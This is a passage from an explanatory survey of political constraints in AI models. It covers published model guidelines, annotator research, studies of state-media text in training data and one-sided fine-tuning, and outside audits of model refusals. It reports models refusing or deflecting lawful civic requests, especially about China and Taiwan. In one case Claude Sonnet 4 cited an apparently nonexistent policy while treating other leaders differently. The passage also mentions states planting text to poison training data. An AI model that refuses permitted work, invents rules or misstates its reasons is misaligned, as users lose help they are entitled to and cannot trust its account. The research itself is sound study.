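OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a long public document on how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI revised the October 2025 text in December 2025 and again in August 2026. The company's *Model Release Notes* mention no change to the rules on contested topics in either revision, although the August revision clarifies how a model should handle false or unsupported premises, which political questions often contain.

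The rules treat questions differently according to their kind:

- On a factual question, the model should rely on evidence and favour the position with the strongest scientific support.
- On a moral or ethical question, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should generally give context and perspectives without taking a stance.
- On fundamental violations of human rights, such as slavery or genocide, it should say clearly that they are wrong.

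So the model should look up who administers T and stay neutral on who ought to have it. This resembles the earlier division between fact rules and value rules, with an exception for values that OpenAI does not consider open to dispute. People can disagree about which category a question belongs in. For example, many people on each side of the abortion debate regard it as a question of fundamental human rights.

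OpenAI also tells the model to give each view attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support", but acceptance and evidence can favor different views. If most people accept C's claim to T but most of the documents support D's, an annotator would need a more specific instruction to know which answer to prefer.

OpenAI's rules are stricter about what a model leaves out or refuses to discuss. They forbid a model to pursue its own agenda by steering users, and they count selective emphasis, omission of viewpoints and refusal to engage with controversial topics as steering. OpenAI reasons that refusing to discuss a polarising event "implicitly endorses the status quo narrative". In its example, a user asks for the story of Tiananmen Square. OpenAI rejects both a refusal and a deflection that pleasantly describes the square's monuments and national celebrations. Under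 China's service standard, by contrast, a developer could include the same question in the bank of questions its model must refuse.

Each of these worked examples resembles a record in preference data, except that OpenAI often adds its reason, so readers can dispute it. In one example, a user asks whether it is OK to celebrate Independence Day. OpenAI approves of a warm yes that mentions honouring history and appreciating freedom. It rejects an answer that turns to marginalised communities and the work that remains, saying this implies a correct way to celebrate. A conservative reader would probably agree, while a progressive one might object that the approved answer also expresses a view of the holiday. If OpenAI had not published its reason, an outsider who saw many such pairs of answers might suspect a rule favouring patriotism.

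Balance is only a default, which developers who build on OpenAI's models can override. In one of the document's examples, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. The model should comply, even though the user may not know about the instruction. The foreign ministry of C could therefore build a service that always calls T part of C, subject to OpenAI's separate rules against some kinds of deception. OpenAI makes a stronger promise for its own products, saying in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it will never use hidden system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in ChatGPT.

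The rule that no topic is off limits has the lowest level of authority in OpenAI's document, so context alone can override it, while only an explicit instruction can override the default of objectivity. OpenAI therefore protects balance in a model's answers more firmly than it protects users from getting no answer.

OpenAI publishes successive versions of its guidelines, so anyone can compare them without a leak like the one Politico needed. In the first version, OpenAI (2024) argued against using fixed rules to decide how to approach controversial topics, and preferred defaults that developers and users could change. The later version keeps that approach and adds many detailed examples.

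### Anthropic's rules on even-handedness

Anthropic trains its Claude models on a document it calls a constitution. *Two Surprising Things About Claude's Constitution* quotes the January 2026 text's aim for Claude to be seen as "fair and trustworthy by people across the political spectrum". As at OpenAI, balance is adjustable. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) lists balanced perspectives on controversial topics among the defaults that operators (businesses that build on Claude) can switch off, for example to produce one-sided material for debate practice.

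Anthropic had already given more detail in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025). Claude should avoid volunteering political opinions, use neutral terms instead of loaded ones where possible, and present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. When asked, it should make the best case for most viewpoints, in terms their supporters would recognise.

Anthropic uses "character training", which rewards its model, Claude, for answers that closely match a list of written traits. One trait is to answer so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal. Others are to respect traditional values as well as progressive ones, and not to push people to challenge their own views. These are deliberate training rules about political answers, so they count as political constraints in the same sense as xAI's instructions, though they name both sides.

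This kind of symmetry can conflict with accuracy. If almost all conservatives believe a false claim about crime and almost all liberals reject it, a model that gives the correct answer will sound partisan to some listeners. The same would be true if the sides were reversed, say on a claim about nuclear power. Anthropic separately requires factual accuracy on every topic, but the published traits don't rank symmetry and accuracy. Another trait bars rhetoric that could "unduly alter people's political views", which can conflict with making the best case for a viewpoint on request, depending largely on how a grader reads "unduly".

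Fortune (2025) observed that Anthropic published this account as the Trump administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI". The timing is no better evidence of political influence here than it was for Apple. Anthropic says it has trained models on traits like these since early 2024, before Trump returned to office, though outsiders have only its word for the date. If the date is right, the campaign could explain why Anthropic published the rules but not why it adopted them. In *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), Anthropic repeats the commitment and says that three outside organisations, including the Foundation for American Innovation and the Collective Intelligence Project, are reviewing how its models handle free expression and political conversation.

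At all three companies, someone has to decide whether a question has more than one reasonable side. xAI's test is whether both sides have merit, OpenAI's is whether there is a valid opposing perspective, and Anthropic's is whether a consensus exists. These tests are nearly equivalent, but a tutor at xAI and a grader at Anthropic could still give the same question about gender or immigration opposite labels. An outsider learns more from a list of how each company has classified specific questions than from the general principle.

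Such lists may exist in documents the public doesn't see. OpenAI says its published rules don't fully describe its training or cover every internal policy distinction. Anthropic also gives Claude guidelines that are more specific than its constitution, and requires that they never conflict with it.

### How annotators experience client instructions

Interviews help explain why annotators follow rules they might not have chosen. Milagros Miceli, Martin Schuessler and Tianling Yang spent several weeks at two companies that label images for clients. Their paper, *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), reports that clients and managers imposed the categories, and that people at the companies largely took this for granted. Earlier research had mostly blamed biased labels on annotators' subjectivity.

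In *The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022), Miceli and Julian Posada studied outsourced data work for platforms in Venezuela and a company in Argentina. They examined 210 instruction documents and interviewed 55 workers, managers and clients. They found that the clients' view of the world entered the data through the instructions, and that workers who depended on the income came to obey those instructions. Software and performance scores further limited the workers' choices.

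These studies suggest that annotators who disagree with a political rule will often follow it anyway. However, the studies were not about political clauses in chatbot training, and xAI's tutors may have more bargaining power than workers in Venezuela.

### What leaked guidelines leave open

Leaked guidelines are not a random sample. Some are leaked by disgruntled workers and others through carelessness. *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* (Ticong, 2025) reports that Scale AI, a large data-labelling company, left confidential training materials for Meta, Google and xAI in unsecured Google Docs, some of which anyone could edit. Carelessness has little to do with politics, but workers and editors are more likely to publicise contentious documents.

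That selection can be severe. Suppose that 5 out of 100 guidelines contain a contentious political clause, and that each of those has a 20% chance of reaching the press, against 1% for the rest. On average, one contentious guideline and 0.95 ordinary ones would become public. About half of the public guidelines would then contain such a clause, compared with 5% of all guidelines. Nobody knows the real rates, so we can't use three companies' documents to estimate how common political constraints are in the industry.

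A guideline also doesn't show how consistently annotators applied it. Measuring that would require the labels they produced, and none of the reports on xAI, Apple or Surge included them. OpenAI's models don't fully comply with the company's own published *Model Spec*. OpenAI measured compliance of 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. Those figures cover everything in the document, including tone and safety, so compliance with the political rules alone could be higher or lower.

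The effect on the finished model is harder still to establish. Its behavior also depends on the bulk text, other fine-tuning data and instructions that the company adds at deployment. Grok's antisemitic answers in July 2025, for instance, followed a change to its system prompt, so they are poor evidence of the effect of the tutors' guidelines. Apple might have used its ratings to train a model, to test an existing one or both, and a rating used only for testing does not change the weights unless someone acts on the result. To find out what a political rule in training data does, researchers have to train models with and without it and compare them.

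## Training-data studies: what political text does to a model

Several research groups have varied the text that a model learned from, such as censored encyclopedias, government-scripted news or one-sided answers about economics, and measured what the model then produced.

### Two Chinese encyclopedias

The earliest comparison, *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021), predates chatbots. It used word embeddings that other researchers had built with the same algorithm from two encyclopedias, one set from Chinese-language Wikipedia and one from Baidu Baike. An embedding turns each word into a list of numbers, so that words with similar uses end up close together. China blocks Chinese-language Wikipedia, and people there mostly use Baidu Baike, whose staff review every edit before it appears.

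Yang and Roberts measured whether political words were closer to positive words, such as synonyms of "stability", or to negative ones, such as synonyms of "chaos". They expressed the gap between the encyclopedias in standard deviations, where 0.5 is conventionally medium and 0.8 large. In the Baidu Baike embeddings, associations were more negative by 0.50 for words about democracy and more positive by 1.05 for words about the Communist Party. Some results depended on the word list. Words about freedom scored 0.62 lower in Baidu Baike with the first list, but almost the same in both encyclopedias with a general dictionary of positive and negative words.

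They then used the embeddings to build programs that classify news headlines as positive or negative, with identical training labels. The best program had similar accuracy with Baidu Baike (82.8%) and Wikipedia (81.6%), but the errors tended in different directions. In one pair of programs, the Baidu Baike version marked a headline about Taiwan's president hoping that Hong Kong could enjoy democracy as negative, while the Wikipedia version and the human labellers marked it positive.

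Yang and Roberts acknowledge that they couldn't separate the effect of censorship from that of other differences between the two encyclopedias. For example, Baidu Baike had 16 times as many entries, and the two had different contributors.

### Government scripts in an open corpus

*State media control influences large language models*, by Waight, Yang, Roberts and colleagues, comes closer to isolating the state's role. The paper, published in *Nature* in May 2026, reports six linked studies. The researchers started with 530,694 Chinese newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to central government scripts, and added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. They call all of this text "state-coordinated".

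In the first study, the researchers searched CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training models, for pages that shared many five-word sequences with these articles. About 3.1 million of the 189 million Chinese-language pages matched, or 1.64%. The rate was between 3% and 24% for pages that mentioned particular political leaders and institutions, and near the overall rate for pages about soccer and the weather. Two assistants checked a sample of page-article pairs just above the matching threshold. One judged that 86% involved copying, and the other 95%.

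Only about 12% of the matched pages came from a known government or news site. The ten sites with the most matches included those of a biotech company and a machine manufacturer. A developer who blocked every official outlet would therefore still collect most of this text.

Waight and colleagues also report that the matched pages outnumber those from Chinese Wikipedia by 41 to 1, but that figure compares text found anywhere on the web with pages from a single site. The fairer comparison is about 12 to 1, which they found by searching for Wikipedia's text in the same way as the state's.

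*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) used a different collection and counted only pages on state outlets' own sites, which made up 0.2% of Chinese-language pages. This is compatible with the 1.64% figure because the count excludes copies on other sites. State outlets can have a much larger share in smaller languages, such as Uyghur, where they supply 17.8% of pages.

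State media's share of all English pages fell from 0.36% in 2013 to 0.19% in 2025. Li and colleagues include independent public broadcasters such as the BBC in that total. Outlets under government editorial control supplied 39% of the state media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. (These figures use the 2025 classification of outlets throughout. With the 2022 classification, the rise is from 33% to 82%.) The last sharp rise came after independent outlets began to opt out of web crawling, which left a larger share of the remaining state media text under government control, although no rule required this.

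### Traces in commercial models

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues looked for traces of state-coordinated text in the finished models. They picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of that text and about as many typical of other Chinese web pages. They gave five models the first ten words of each phrase and counted the phrase as memorised if a model's continuation nearly matched the original.

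The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state-coordinated phrases, a rate at least as high as for the ordinary ones. Models memorise only a small part of what they train on, so even these rates suggest that the text was in the training data. Waight and colleagues also estimated that the official phrases were harder to predict than the ordinary ones, which makes it less likely that the models simply guessed them. Memorisation does not show how much of this text a company used or whether it affected any answer.

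### Adding the text to an open model

To test cause and effect, Waight and colleagues continued the pre-training of Llama 2 13b, an open-weight model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese. They made three versions:

- one trained on scripted news
- one trained on unscripted news from the same state-controlled press, matched by topic, year and length
- one trained on ordinary Chinese web pages, with pages resembling state-coordinated text removed

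Each version received up to 64,000 examples and then the same fine-tuning on English instructions. Waight and colleagues then asked 144 questions in Chinese about China, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to China than the answer from a model without the extra Chinese text. If the extra text made no difference, GPT-4o would rate 50% of the answers as more favourable.

After 6,400 scripted examples, the score was almost 80%. The other two versions also became more favourable, but less so. Some of the effect therefore comes from Chinese text in general and some from the state-controlled press, but the scripts have an additional effect. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the version trained on web pages answered yes, as the original had. The version trained on unscripted news answered no and described a hybrid system, and the one trained on scripts answered that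 China is a democratic country.

This is the only one of the six studies in which the researchers changed the training text themselves, so it provides the best evidence of causation. It is a poor guide to the size of the effect in commercial models because Llama 2 had little other Chinese text to counterbalance the additions, and text used late in training affects models more strongly. The effect weakened when Waight and colleagues translated the fine-tuning examples into Chinese, but they found the same pattern in a newer model, Llama 3.1.

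### The same question in Chinese and English

The experiment also showed that training on Chinese scripts changed answers most when the questions were in Chinese. If commercial models were trained on similar text, they should describe China's government more favorably in Chinese than in English.

Waight and colleagues registered this prediction in advance and tested it on GPT-3.5. They translated the answers so that nine assistants could compare each pair without knowing which was originally in Chinese. For 70 questions about China, the assistants judged the Chinese answer more favourable 75.3% of the time. For 191 questions about other countries, they did so 52.8% of the time, close to chance.

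A larger version used 828 questions about six countries, with language models as judges. On questions about China, the judges rated the Chinese-language answer more favourable in 69% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 73% for GPT-3.5, 84% for GPT-4o and 88% for Claude Opus. The results for Britain and the United States showed no clear pattern. Several models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea when answering in Chinese.

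These percentages show how often one answer was more favourable, but not by how much. A model whose Chinese answers were all slightly more favourable would score 100%. The percentages also don't show which answer was more accurate, since the English answers used for comparison could themselves be unfair to China.

In the fifth study, the researchers replaced their own questions with ones real people had written about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. They took 822 from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. Once again, every model they tested answered more favourably in Chinese.

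### Comparing 37 countries

The language gap could also arise because people write more warmly about their own country in their own language, without any government involvement. If that were the only cause, the gap should appear as often in countries with a free press as in those without one.

For the last study, Waight and colleagues chose 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language. They asked four commercial models roughly 134 questions per country, in that language and in English, and compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index. The less free the press, the more often the national-language answer was more favourable to the government than the English one. In the countries with the freest press, the answers differed little or the national-language ones were slightly less favourable.

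This is a correlation, and countries with controlled media differ from the rest in many ways. But the trend did not appear when the researchers asked about the United States and China in the same languages, so it isn't a general tendency to favor governments in those languages. The trend also held when they used Spanish instead of English for comparison.

The commercial models in the published paper are old. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* reports that the pattern remained when the same researchers repeated the work in 38 countries with GPT-5.5, OpenAI's newest model at the time.

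Waight and colleagues acknowledge that each of the six studies has a plausible alternative explanation, but they argue that media control explains all six together better than any alternative. This inference is reasonable for China, where they traced the text itself, but weaker for the other countries, where they measured only press freedom scores and the models' answers.

### Inherited constraints and deliberate ones

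Waight and colleagues distinguish this influence from direct control, in which a government regulates a model or its developer changes it. In Good Authority, they write that they have "no evidence that governments were deliberately trying" to influence language models in the past, though they expect attempts in future. The dates of the scripted articles support their claim about the past. Newspapers printed the articles between 2012 and 2022, almost entirely before ChatGPT existed, so the writers must have had human readers in mind.

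Other people do seem to publish text to influence models. *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes an editor at NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, as saying that state-backed sites often publish false claims mainly to get them into AI models. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes an experiment that tests this kind of deliberate planting with text that favours one company over a rival.

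Is text that a state shaped for newspaper readers, and that a developer later collected unknowingly, a deliberate constraint on the model? Suppose that C's information ministry orders newspapers to call territory T part of C. The same article could reach a model in three ways:

- A foreign developer collects it along with billions of other pages and never notices it.
- The ministry posts thousands of copies online in the hope that developers will collect them.
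- A developer in C adds it to the training data because the developer's rules favour official sources.

Only the last case involves a political constraint. The first is better called an inherited constraint, because the slant in the article was intended but nobody meant to carry it into the model. In the second, the ministry deliberately manipulates the data, but the developer has no rule about T.

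The ministry wanted people to absorb its line, and a chatbot that repeats the line serves that purpose. This is a good reason to hold the ministry responsible for the content, but it doesn't show that the developer made a choice.

Someone who investigates an inherited constraint will find no written rule, no annotator who remembers it and no earlier version of the guideline to compare. The developer can truthfully deny having a rule about T. Because there is no rule to delete, the developer has to change the mix of training text or correct the model's answers later in training.

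Either remedy could introduce a deliberate constraint. A developer who removes government-controlled media has to make a political judgment about which outlets qualify. Removal may also discard a substantial share of the text in some languages. By Li and colleagues' figures, government-controlled outlets supply about a tenth of all Uyghur web pages (58.5% of 17.8%). Since the findings are now public, a developer who leaves such text in can be expected to know the risk, although knowing about an influence is different from writing a rule to produce it.

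Some slant in Chinese models probably comes from both the Chinese text they learn from and the state's rules for training data. Waight and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 with GPT-4o and found R1's answers more favourable to China for 99% of their questions. R1 may have learned from more Chinese text, and its developer is also subject to China's standards for training data, so we can't tell from this comparison how much each contributed.

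### Small sets of one-sided answers

The clause about T affects far fewer examples than bulk text contains, so fine-tuning experiments are more relevant to it. For *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) had a language model answer 200 economics questions from a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced viewpoint. The researchers checked that the answers were factually defensible. All were dry and academic, and none named parties or politicians.

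The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 separately on each dataset, then asked about subjects that the dataset did not cover, such as criminal justice and the environment. Another model scored the political lean of each answer on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers repeated the test with smaller datasets that resembled ordinary business data.

| Fine-tuning data | Number of examples | Average shift on other subjects (positive means left) |
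|---|---|---|
| Economics, right-leaning | 200 | −0.186 |
| Economics, left-leaning | 200 | +0.168 |
| Practical business and finance, right-leaning | 62 | −0.135 |
| Practical business and finance, left-leaning | 62 | +0.131 |
| Workplace advice with a focus on diversity | 50 | +0.152 |

Fifty examples about hiring and office conflicts shifted the model's answers on other subjects nearly as much as 200 examples about economics did. The shift extended to everyday topics such as holidays and food, but answers to questions with no political associations, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, barely changed.

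Other measurements show smaller effects. On an established set of opinion survey questions, the model's partisan score fell from 0.05 to 0.01 after right-leaning training and rose to 0.07 after left-leaning training. Gemma-3, an open-weight model from Google, shifted by only −0.04 and +0.09 on the main test. When Graham and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of ordinary assistant data, the left-leaning shift fell by about half, and the right-leaning shift remained significant in only two of ten subject areas. Political examples make up a far smaller share of real fine-tuning data. The Swiss developers' 226 questions about their charter, for instance, were among about four million examples.

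Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) also found that training a model on one political topic changed its stance on others. In *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, they used four open-weight models and about 6,000 questions on six topics, each question with a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer. If training on the clause about T has a similar effect, it could change answers about other territories, or about C's government, that no annotator rated.

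Training a model on nonpolitical preferences doesn't always shift its politics as expected. Graham and colleagues found that training GPT-4.1 on a taste for country music moved it to the right, while a taste for pop and hip-hop moved it to the left. But in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), models trained to support coastal or southern American teams did not become liberal and conservative, respectively, as predicted. Their answers to nine political questions became more variable, and the two models mostly resembled each other.

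Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026), in *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, fine-tuned models on matching sets of 52,304 articles from Wikipedia or from Grokipedia, xAI's AI-written alternative. They measured how often each model accepted the arguments of simulated left-wing and right-wing users. Without this training, the models were more receptive to left-leaning users. Elbouanani and colleagues report that fine-tuning on different political text could largely erase or even reverse that gap. A smaller gap means a model treats the two sides more equally, but it doesn't show that the model has become more accurate, since the users' arguments may not have been equally good.

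### What happens to factual accuracy

None of these researchers measured how many political facts a model got right before and after training. Graham and colleagues tested their models on arithmetic word problems, and nearly all stayed within one percentage point of the original score. The exception was a model trained on false claims about food safety, whose score fell by 16.2 points.

A model can keep its arithmetic skills and still give false answers about politics. One of the right-leaning economics models generated the claim that genetic differences cause most of the gap between Black and white Americans' IQ scores. Graham and colleagues call this claim pseudoscience, and the original model's answer had dismissed it. The question was leading, so the result doesn't establish how common such errors are, but it does show that training on defensible answers can produce indefensible ones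 on another subject. A proper test would use questions with documented answers, half awkward for the left and half for the right, and count the errors in both directions.

### The missing experiment on guidelines

None of these experiments varied an annotation guideline and measured its effect on annotators' labels and, through them, on a finished model. Graham and colleagues came closest, because they gave written instructions to the model that produced their training answers. But they reviewed the answers themselves before using them, so they tested the effect of one-sided examples, not of an instruction that annotators might ignore, misread or resist.

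The missing experiment would not be hard to design. Researchers could give the clause about T to only some of the annotators, as in the relabelling test described earlier, and then train one copy of a model on each group's labels. They could ask both copies about T, other disputes and checkable facts. This would also fill a second gap, since all the experiments above trained models to imitate text and none used one-sided preference data.

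Even that experiment would show only what a clause can do under laboratory conditions. It couldn't show that a particular company had used one, because different training data can produce the same lean. In Graham and colleagues' tests, even training on the balanced economics answers moved GPT-4.1 to the right. Someone who tested that model without seeing its training records might conclude that its developer had ordered a conservative slant, although the instruction was to be balanced.

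## Testing finished models from outside: refusals and slant

Outsiders who can't see a developer's training data or guidelines can still audit the finished model by sending it a planned set of requests and comparing the answers. Some audits count refusals and deflections. Others measure slant, a systematic lean towards one political side in the answers a model does give.

Different training data can produce the same behaviour, so how much an auditor can infer about a rule depends on what they compare. A gap between one model's answers to two nearly identical requests has far fewer possible explanations than a gap between two models, which differ in almost everything.

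### Chinese and American models on the same questions

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, mostly from 2023. They drew the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually, and events censored on Chinese social media. They asked each model every question in 100 separate conversations.

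When the questions were in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8%.

The difference in accuracy was smaller. Pan and Xu called an answer completely inaccurate if it lacked the key parts of the correct one, such as the fact that Gao Yu is a journalist whom the authorities arrested. By this standard, 8% to 22% of the Chinese models' responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% of the American models'. Some wrong answers disputed the question's premise and others left out the main facts. One described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology. That answer hides the truth as effectively as a refusal would, but a weak model might also produce it if Liu's name rarely appeared in its training text.

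Pan and Xu tried to rule out explanations other than a deliberate constraint. If the models refused merely because they had learned from China's censored web, they should refuse much more often in Chinese than in English. They did refuse more often in Chinese, but the difference was much smaller than that between Chinese and American models. If Chinese developers had less money or more cautious customers, the gap between Chinese and American models should also appear on harmless subjects. That gap was much narrower on 30 less sensitive questions, which covered topics that people in China can read about on Baidu's search engine.

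Both checks make it more likely that a constraint was deliberate, but neither proves it. A model can carry what it learned in one language into another. Subjects that are safe to discuss in China are also better documented there, so a model has more to say about them. ChatGLM, which refused least of the four, came out before China's Interim Measures took effect in August 2023. This is consistent with regulation having raised the refusal rate, but ChatGLM is a single model, and its academic origins might also explain the difference. Pan and Xu say their study doesn't establish a causal link.

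### How a gap between groups can mislead

A more recent audit shows how fragile such comparisons can be. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested four American models, four Chinese ones and two small open-weight models. They first tested whether Chinese models are especially reluctant about politics or just more cautious in general, by matching 58 harmful political requests with 58 harmful non-political ones of similar severity, such as help with hacking.

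The Chinese models refused 88.8% of the political requests and the American models 64.7%, a gap of 24.1 percentage points. On the non-political requests, the rates were 100% and 94.3%, a gap of 5.7 points. The part of the difference that is specific to politics is therefore

(88.8 − 64.7) − (100 − 94.3) = 18.4 points

That looks like a sizeable political constraint, but it rests on only eight models. To check how easily chance could produce such a gap, Liu and colleagues divided the eight into two groups of four in all 70 possible ways, ignoring nationality. About 17 of the 70 divisions gave a gap at least as large, so p = 0.243. Researchers usually want p below 0.05 before treating a result as more than chance.

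The individual American models show where the gap came from. GPT-5.5 refused 89.7% of the political requests and Claude Opus 4.7 refused 87.9%, which is about the Chinese average. GPT-4o refused 60.3% and Gemini 3.5 Flash only 20.7%. Without those two, the American averages are 88.8% for political requests and 99.1% for the others, and the calculation becomes

(88.8 − 88.8) − (100 − 99.1) = −0.9 points

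Whether the Chinese models look unusual depends on which American models they are compared with. An auditor who compared them only with GPT-5.5 and Claude would have found no political gap.

Another problem is that most people would want a model to refuse these requests, which were for help with things like rigging an election, planning a coup or persecuting an ethnic group. A high refusal rate may therefore show good safety training. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine? (2025)* tries to separate safety refusals from political ones by removing the political details from prompts.

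### Twin requests

The same researchers then used a much stronger design, in which each model serves as its own comparison. They wrote requests from an ordinary citizen about lawful, nonviolent activity and varied three things:

- **Country.** The request named two cities in China, two in a foreign democracy, or two invented ones. For a new minimum-wage policy, these were Guangzhou and Wuhan, Lyon and Marseille, and Riverton and Oakvale.
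- **Organising.** The citizen wanted help either to bring people together, for example in a petition, boycott or strike, or to research and write something alone.
- **Side.** The citizen either supported or opposed the government's policy.

This gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 versions of each request, or 216 political requests across 18 policy topics. The researchers added 12 controls with no political content, such as a charity book drive for a library. Half of the controls involved organising other people.

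Within each set, the requests for different countries differed only in the names of the cities and the government. A model that refuses because a request is about strikes should refuse the one about Lyon as often as the one about Guangzhou. The requests about invented cities test whether naming a real place affects the response.

The table gives the percentage of requests in English that each group refused.

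| Models | China | Foreign democracy | Invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1 | 24.0 | 28.5 |
| Four American models | 22.9 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Two small open-weight models | 36.8 | 22.2 | 22.2 |

Changing the country to China raised the Chinese models' refusal rate by about 62 percentage points. Across the four models, the increase ranged from 38 points for ByteDance's Doubao to 79 for DeepSeek. In one case, Moonshot's Kimi gave a practical plan for organising a petition in a Canadian city, but when the cities were Chinese, it gave no plan and referred the user to official channels.

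The other two factors had smaller effects. For the Chinese models, the refusal rates were:

| | Writing alone | Organising others |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting the government | 23.6% | 53.7% |
| Opposing the government | 41.7% | 65.7% |

Organising added 27.1 points on average, and opposing the government added 15.0. Liu and colleagues chose these factors because earlier research on Chinese social media found that censors often tolerated criticism but removed posts that could lead to collective action. The models showed a similar pattern, refusing a citizen who wanted to organise a rally for the government more often than one who wanted to write alone against it.

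The evidence on organising is weaker than the evidence on country. DeepSeek refused organising requests slightly less often than other requests, so the average increase comes from the remaining three models. Organising also raised refusals by 8 points among the non-political controls, which leaves about 19 points specific to politics. That remainder was not statistically significant (p = 0.26) in a cautious test that allows for having only four Chinese models.

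### The spread to criticism, and the shift to deflection

Chinese models refused 42% of requests that asked only for criticism, averaged across the three kinds of place. That figure should have been low if the models had copied the censors' reported tolerance of criticism.

The Chinese models could distinguish criticism from organising, but their refusals didn't follow that distinction consistently. To test this ability, Liu and colleagues gave the models the same requests in Chinese, but asked only whether each one involved mobilising people. Three of the four completed the whole task, and they correctly classified 95.2% of the requests to write alone as not mobilising anyone.

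The researchers offer several explanations but can't distinguish between them. Developers may restrict too much because regulators punish a missed violation more than an unnecessary refusal, much as the spot checks in China's annotation standard do. Safety training on other harms may also have carried over to political requests, or the training text may have made the models more likely to refuse.

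When the researchers repeated the experiment in Chinese, the models gave heavily qualified help or steered the user towards official channels in 23% of political answers, compared with 2% in English. Measured by open refusals alone, the effect of naming China therefore appeared to fall from 62 points in English to about 18 in Chinese. Counting these partial answers as failures to help raised the Chinese figure to 32 points. The effect of organising was nearly the same in both languages.

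An auditor who counts only refusals would therefore underestimate how often these models withhold help in Chinese. China's service standard limits refusals, which may encourage models to withhold help in other ways. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment (2026)* describes a similar shift in models that interpret images.

The twin requests show that the word "China" changes what these models do, but not when in training the models acquired this sensitivity or whether anyone intended it. That uncertainty is hard to dismiss because the American models also refused almost only when the request concerned China.

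### American models and restrictive governments

The Oversight Board is a body of outside experts that rules on Meta's content decisions and is financed through a trust that Meta funded. The Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) reports a test of ten models, eight American and two from DeepSeek. Meta made one of the ten but had no part in the research.

The Board chose five places that enforce laws against criticising those in power (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States). It used seven kinds of request. Two asked for critical material (a protest flyer and a satirical limerick). Three asked for a yes-or-no opinion on whether a leader or institution had done a good job, deserved support or deserved protest. The last two asked for an argument justifying violence and a limerick depicting or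 endorsing it. With four targets per place and five repetitions, the Board obtained 13,524 usable answers. It sent every request in English from Australia and switched off the hosting companies' optional filters.

The models refused 34% of requests for critical material about the restrictive places and 14% of those about the permissive ones. For both groups, they declined 41% of requests for opinions and nearly all requests for violent material.

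The American models varied widely. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 59% of the requests for critical material about restrictive places and 16% of those about permissive ones, a wider gap than for either DeepSeek model. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused 30% of the requests about restrictive places and none about permissive ones, while Grok 4 Fast refused none in either group. An audit that compared only the averages for "American" and "Chinese" models would have hidden these differences.

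When models gave opinions, they were more likely to endorse permissive governments than restrictive ones, but also more likely to answer that there was no good reason to protest against a restrictive one. The explanations suggest that this was often for the user's safety. Risk was mentioned in 57% of the answers against protesting in restrictive places, compared with 12% in permissive places. DeepSeek's models showed a stronger slant on China, with DeepSeek-V3 giving a favourable answer in all 60 of its usable opinions about Chinese leaders and institutions.

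Some refusals cited local law. Gemini 3 Pro declined to criticise the King of Thailand because of Thai laws against insulting the monarchy, although the request came from Australia. Others cited company policies that apparently don't exist. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to make a flyer against Turkey's president and added, "This applies to any political figure, regardless of country", but it made flyers against Donald Trump and King Charles every time.

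The Oversight Board could not determine the cause. The possible causes it lists are patterns in the training text, the combined effects of later training, and deliberate restrictions, alone or together. Taiwan's results give reason to doubt that the models were simply applying each place's laws. Taiwan had the fifth-highest refusal rate, although its people are free to criticise their government. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of the requests for critical material about Taiwan, compared with 7.5% for the other permissive places. Perhaps Taiwan's connection with China made the subject seem delicate, or perhaps someone had marked it as sensitive, as Apple did in its instructions for annotators.

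The Board warns that people in Brisbane might get less help with a protest about China or Saudi Arabia. Its flyer request supports this only indirectly, because the protest was set in the country concerned, where a flyer could get someone arrested. Repeating the request with the protest in Brisbane, but against the same government, would show whether a model gives less help because of the risk to the user or because it avoids criticising that government.

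*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About (2025)*, another comparison across models and languages, found that some of the refusals it counted occurred because the model did not recognise the politician it was asked about.

### Measuring slant

A model can answer every question and still favour one side. In *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Schaul (2026) asked six models more than two dozen questions on American politics for *The Washington Post*, such as whether to abolish the electoral college. Schaul limited each answer to 30 words, then read the answers and recorded whether they contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both.

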